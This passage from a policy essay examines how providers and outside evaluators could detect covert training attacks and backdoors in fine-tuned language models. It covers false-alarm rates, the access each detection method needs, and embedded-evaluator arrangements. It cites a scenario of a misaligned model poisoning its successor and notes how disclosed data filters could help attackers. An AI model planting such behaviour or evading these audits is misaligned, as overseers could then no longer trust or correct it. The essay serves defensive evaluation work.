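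### False alarms at commercial scale

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most fine-tuning jobs are presumably harmless. Let π be the share of jobs that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile jobs that the check catches and *f* the share of harmless jobs that it flags. The probability that a flagged job is really hostile is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

OpenAI reported in an older announcement that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is hostile. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent's best result implies that it would catch about 56 of the 100 hostile jobs and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 5.3% of the flagged jobs would be hostile. If a person spent an hour reviewing each flagged job, the provider would pay for more than 1,000 hours of work to find 56 attacks. If only one job in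 10,000 were hostile, about one in 180 flagged jobs would be an attack.

For half the alarms to be real in the first case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,800. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, the provider would need to audit about 5,300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm. The combined audits raised no false alarms on five harmless models, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how they would perform in a commercial service.

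Some false alarms were partly right. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes complied with harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful or coherent. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer has no bad intentions. Such an alarm might be useful to a provider that wants to keep unsafe models off its service, but a provider looking for attackers would be accusing an honest customer. Other alarms were simply wrong. The agent gave high scores to a model trained on a standard protein dataset because it misclassified the data as containing false medical information.

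Customers already complain about blocked jobs. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer wrote that OpenAI had rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's safety tests now failed them with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again. Outsiders can't verify that either dataset was harmless, but the second case suggests that the test had changed.

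A provider could reduce the harm by investigating flagged jobs further instead of refusing them. It could run a cheap audit on every job, repeat the audit on suspicious jobs, and have people examine those that still look suspicious. However, repetition corrects only for random errors. If the agent misinterprets protein data the same way every time, ten audits will produce the same false alarm.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

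OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which made many of these experiments possible. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed it to organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On July 2, it stopped accepting jobs from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which for many customers will be soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini all shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trained one of these on the last permitted day would have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity for longer. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

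*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from an email to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning.

The withdrawal makes some of the research harder to repeat. Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano for some of their student models, and all 13 models in the auditing study came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Researchers who already fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions until at least April 2027, and can run the resulting models until that October, under a Microsoft schedule from June 2026.

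### Who still offers fine-tuning

Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Google Cloud made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama models. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is not one of Google's newest models, the Gemini 4 series. Experiments through these services may therefore reveal little about how the most advanced closed models respond to trait-carrying data.

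Customers can also move to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If they pay a cloud company to do the training, that company becomes the provider and can see the training job, but it may not be the model's developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced such a service for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen models. Amazon could audit these jobs, but OpenAI and Alibaba would have no particular reason to see them.

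If customers train on their own computers, no outside company can screen the training file, compare it with other customers' jobs or check the usage logs for signs of a backdoor. An honest customer has everything the provider would have had for that job, including the weights from before and after training, and could use the more powerful detection methods. But it would have to know about those methods and pay for the work, and a small business that wants a better customer-service bot may do neither.

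A hostile customer who makes the same move no longer has to pass anyone's checks before using or publishing the model. The first outsider able to notice the attack may be someone who downloads the model but doesn't have the training data that made the auditing agent's questions effective.

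## Which access rules follow for evaluators and the public

A rule that guarantees evaluators "access to the model" may not be enough for them to look for a covert training attack, because most detection methods need a more specific kind of access. The table shows the least access each method would need if the developer cooperated and ran some of the calculations on its own servers.

| Kind of detection | Least access to the model | What else the evaluator needs |
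|---|---|---|
| AuditBench's best questioning tools | Outputs, with control over the format of the prompt | A second language model to write varied prompts |
| Hughes and colleagues' trigger look-up | Outputs, for about 3.6 million queries | Candidate triggers and a behaviour to look for |
| Testing a dataset for a suspected trait | Log-probabilities from the model that wrote the data, or a close relative | The data |
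| Diff Mining | Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, from both versions | Ordinary text |
| Kane and colleagues' test of how readily a model learns a behaviour | Fine-tuning, with control over how many weights change | Examples of the behaviour |
| SALVE's search for a hidden prompt | Gradients through fixed weights | The data |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner | Outputs and attention patterns from one version | A way to score the kind of behaviour |
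| Activation differences | Activations from both versions | Ordinary text |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Both versions' weights | About five clean fine-tuned versions |
| STIFLE's search for a shared trait | Weights before and after each trial run | Several datasets for different tasks |
| Egler and colleagues' auditing agent | Outputs from both versions | The training data |
| Tracing data to the model that wrote it | None | The data and its provenance records |

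Eight of the twelve methods require an earlier version of the model, the training data or both, while only five require a model's internals. An evaluator who can negotiate for only one more kind of access should therefore often ask for an earlier checkpoint or the training data rather than the finished model's internals.

### What each access level would permit

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels are meant for testing dangerous capabilities, so they are less suited to detecting covert training attacks.

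| Level | Earlier versions | Training data | Detection it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Evaluators can query checkpoints from various points in training | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics, and the subjects of fine-tuning | Questioning, trying candidate triggers, and comparing two versions' answers |
| AL2, grey-box | As AL1 | As AL1 | Also Diff Mining, if log-probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, and Kane and colleagues' test, if evaluators can limit which weights change |
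| AL3, white-box | As AL1 | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and of how the developer selected them | Also the trigger scanner and activation differences; SALVE and the auditing agent only if evaluators can use the data itself |

Even the lowest access level includes earlier checkpoints, so an evaluator could compare answers from two versions of the model. But the scheme doesn't specify which checkpoints, and an evaluator needs one from before the suspected training stage and one from after it.

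AL2 gives evaluators no more information about training data than AL1 does, because Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had disclosed more than AL1 requires. At AL3, evaluators get a description of the data and might also get sample fine-tuning examples and controlled querying of the datasets. Controlled querying would be much more useful than samples for finding covert attacks, because a few examples can miss an attack hidden in a small share of the data.

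Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't replace another, and that backdoors remain very hard to find through queries even for someone with the full dataset. This is probably right for pretraining data, which is far too large to read, but it seems too pessimistic for small fine-tuning jobs, given the results of Egler and colleagues' agent.

They also think companies could offer AL2 today without serious security risks. To help evaluators detect covert training attacks, a company could improve on AL2 without offering AL3. It could provide full log-probabilities for checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, and let evaluators search the training data.

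### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. It recognises three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which makes black-box access with checkpoints the minimum. They accept that others may read the Code differently, and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

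The Code may give evaluators more access to training data than the lower levels suggest. According to Charnock and colleagues, an appendix requires companies to give evaluation teams training data, test sets and past results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. An evaluator looking for trait-carrying data has a good argument that the training data is appropriate to the method, but the wording also allows a company to argue that a description of the data is enough.

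The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. More time lets evaluators adapt their tests, but the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one they examined. For most risks this makes the results a little out of date, but for a covert training attack it also gives an insider a chance to act after the audit. Evaluators therefore need either a final check of the released version or a record of everything that changed.

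### What deeper access could cost

Developers have security reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, lists seven kinds of risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The framework rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, which range from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and the computers themselves. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project and, as a developer of closed models, has an interest in how cautious the rules are.

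Several of these risks have little to do with the weights. Somebody could steal the login of an evaluator who can only send queries, or a company could forget to close the account. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. A checkpoint saved before safety training may answer dangerous requests that the finished model would refuse.

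An evaluator who can fine-tune a model could use that access to carry out a covert training attack. The developer can largely prevent this by giving evaluators a disposable copy that never returns to the main line of training. It is harder to safely disclose how the developer filters its data. An honest auditor needs to know what the filters remove, but an attacker could use the same information to work out which data is likely to get through.

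Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires and ending it on a fixed date. They divide responsibility for the protections between developers and evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that close automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens. Although these measures take staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as the other main obstacle, they are ordinary practice in other industries.

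### Internal signals without the weights

Many detection methods need a large calculation inside the model but return a small result, so the developer can give evaluators the result without the raw material. Diff Mining shows how large the difference can be. At 30,000 positions, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the two versions together produce

2 × 30,000 × 100,000 = 6 billion

scores. The evaluator needs only a ranked list of perhaps 100 tokens, which would be of little use to anybody trying to copy the model. Activation differences shrink in much the same way when the method averages them.

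However, limiting results can also limit the investigation, as fixed questions limited some of AuditBench's white-box tools. An evaluator should be able to choose the texts and write new analyses, so somebody has to check each program for attempts to smuggle out weights.

The evaluator also has to know that the developer ran the analysis on the right model. Confidential computing could help by running the analysis in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The chip can sign a statement of which program ran, and the program can record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer substituted a clean copy, the fingerprint would be different. But the evaluator would still need proof that the recorded fingerprint matches that of the model serving customers. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge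 proof would let the developer prove mathematically that a calculation on hidden weights gave a stated result.

Much of this is still only a design. Companies have already built interfaces for log-probabilities and fine-tuning, although OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning service. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let British and American government evaluators test several versions of their safety filters and see details such as the filters' scores. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs also exist, but Charnock and colleagues say they probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

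Companies have since moved faster on a simpler solution, which is to bring the evaluators into the building.

### From testing the final version to working inside the company

Until autumn 2026, most outside evaluators had roughly the access that AL1 describes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that testers received early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI had to approve what the testers published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June 2026, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

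Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. One of its examples is a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor, which would be a covert training attack by a model inside the company. An evaluator who tested only the finished successor would have neither the poisoned data nor the model that wrote it.

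Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Because this defines access by comparison with a group of employees instead of by a list, whether METR can compare checkpoints, search the training data or work with the weights depends on whether those employees can.

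METR's first reports under high access were about how much AI is speeding up AI research, not hidden behaviours, but they show how publication works. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its overall conclusions and say which important evidence it had to leave out.

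METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If METR ever found a backdoor, there might be a good reason to redact the trigger, since publishing it would let other people use the backdoor. But readers would then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR would have to be free to say that it had found a backdoor.

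### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announces work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, the four groups can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list of resources, which includes checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, but doesn't mention weights. The individual terms are narrower than that list.

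| Assessor | Earlier versions | Training data | Internals or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected training checkpoints | Relevant data and records of training interventions | Not in OpenAI's list for its first stage |
| Goodfire | Not stated in OpenAI's description | Not stated in OpenAI's description | Analysis of model internals |
| METR | Can sample relevant checkpoints from one large training run | Records of the model's attempts during that run | Not in OpenAI's list |
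| Transluce | A handful of models, with no earlier checkpoints mentioned | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Not mentioned in its terms |

METR's assignment comes closest to the mix of training data and questions that worked for Egler and colleagues' agent. It concerns a reinforcement learning run, in which a model trains on its own attempts and their scores, so records of those attempts make up much of the training data. But METR's terms cover only that run. If somebody planted a behaviour during pretraining, all of the run's checkpoints could have it.

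Goodfire's work on model internals seems to go beyond anything Charnock and colleagues knew of in January. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well help OpenAI find an outsider's attack, but it offers less reassurance to someone who suspects OpenAI of planting one.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, the nonprofit's staff will have six weeks from early December and can test at least one internal-only model. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so somebody outside the company's management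 would at least hear about any planted behaviour the staff found in an unreleased model.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like" access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive. By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the access OpenAI had initially intended to give, and that talks were continuing. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible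 embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the original agreement, but the scope matters for covert training attacks. An assessor confined to one part of training could do excellent work and still be unable to find a behaviour planted earlier or later.

### Pledges and laws

These arrangements are voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. In Illinois, however, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

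A duty to hire an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor can examine. An audit might consist of reading the company's policies, or it might involve searching its training data and comparing its checkpoints. To be useful against covert training attacks, the rules or contracts would have to specify the search and comparison. They should also let auditors choose the checkpoints and report any refusal, as Transluce can. Otherwise a developer could meet its obligations by offering two clean checkpoints.

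### Access for the public

Most people will never be auditors and can examine closed models only through the ordinary interface. Providers could help independent researchers by offering raw text completion, control over the opening words of an answer and fuller log-probabilities. Those features also help people copy a model or get around its safeguards, so a provider might reasonably limit the features to registered researchers. This is a modest version of the structured access Shevlane proposed.

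Publishing the weights lets anyone use the trigger scanner or measure activations without asking permission, and nobody can redact the results. Other people can also repeat the work. According to EconoTimes' October report, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. Governments benefit as well. Hurel and colleagues note that the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation now includes looking for possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. If a model's weights are open, the center can examine its internals without a foreign developer's cooperation.

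But publishing the weights also gives attackers a model to work on, and the developer can't withdraw it if somebody finds a backdoor. People can also remove the safeguards for purposes unrelated to covert training attacks. The added danger of a new release depends on what is already public. Attackers can use existing open models, even to prepare data that affects unrelated student models, so a new release mainly puts the models derived from it at risk. If it is far more capable than earlier open models, though, other forms of misuse may matter more than covert training attacks.

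Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, the public rarely gets everything in the first table. The weights seldom come with the training data or every earlier checkpoint, though some developers also publish the version from before chat training, which allows a rough comparison. The Pythia and OLMo families are exceptions, with public data and intermediate checkpoints. Tang and colleagues were able to use them to study how pretraining affects subliminal learning, but these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

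Whether to publish a powerful model's weights therefore depends on more than covert training attacks. A developer that publishes them can make attacks easier to find with little extra work. It can release the version from before chat training, say which models wrote its synthetic data, and post fingerprints of the official files so that people who download a copy can check that nobody has altered it. A matching fingerprint would not rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer published it.
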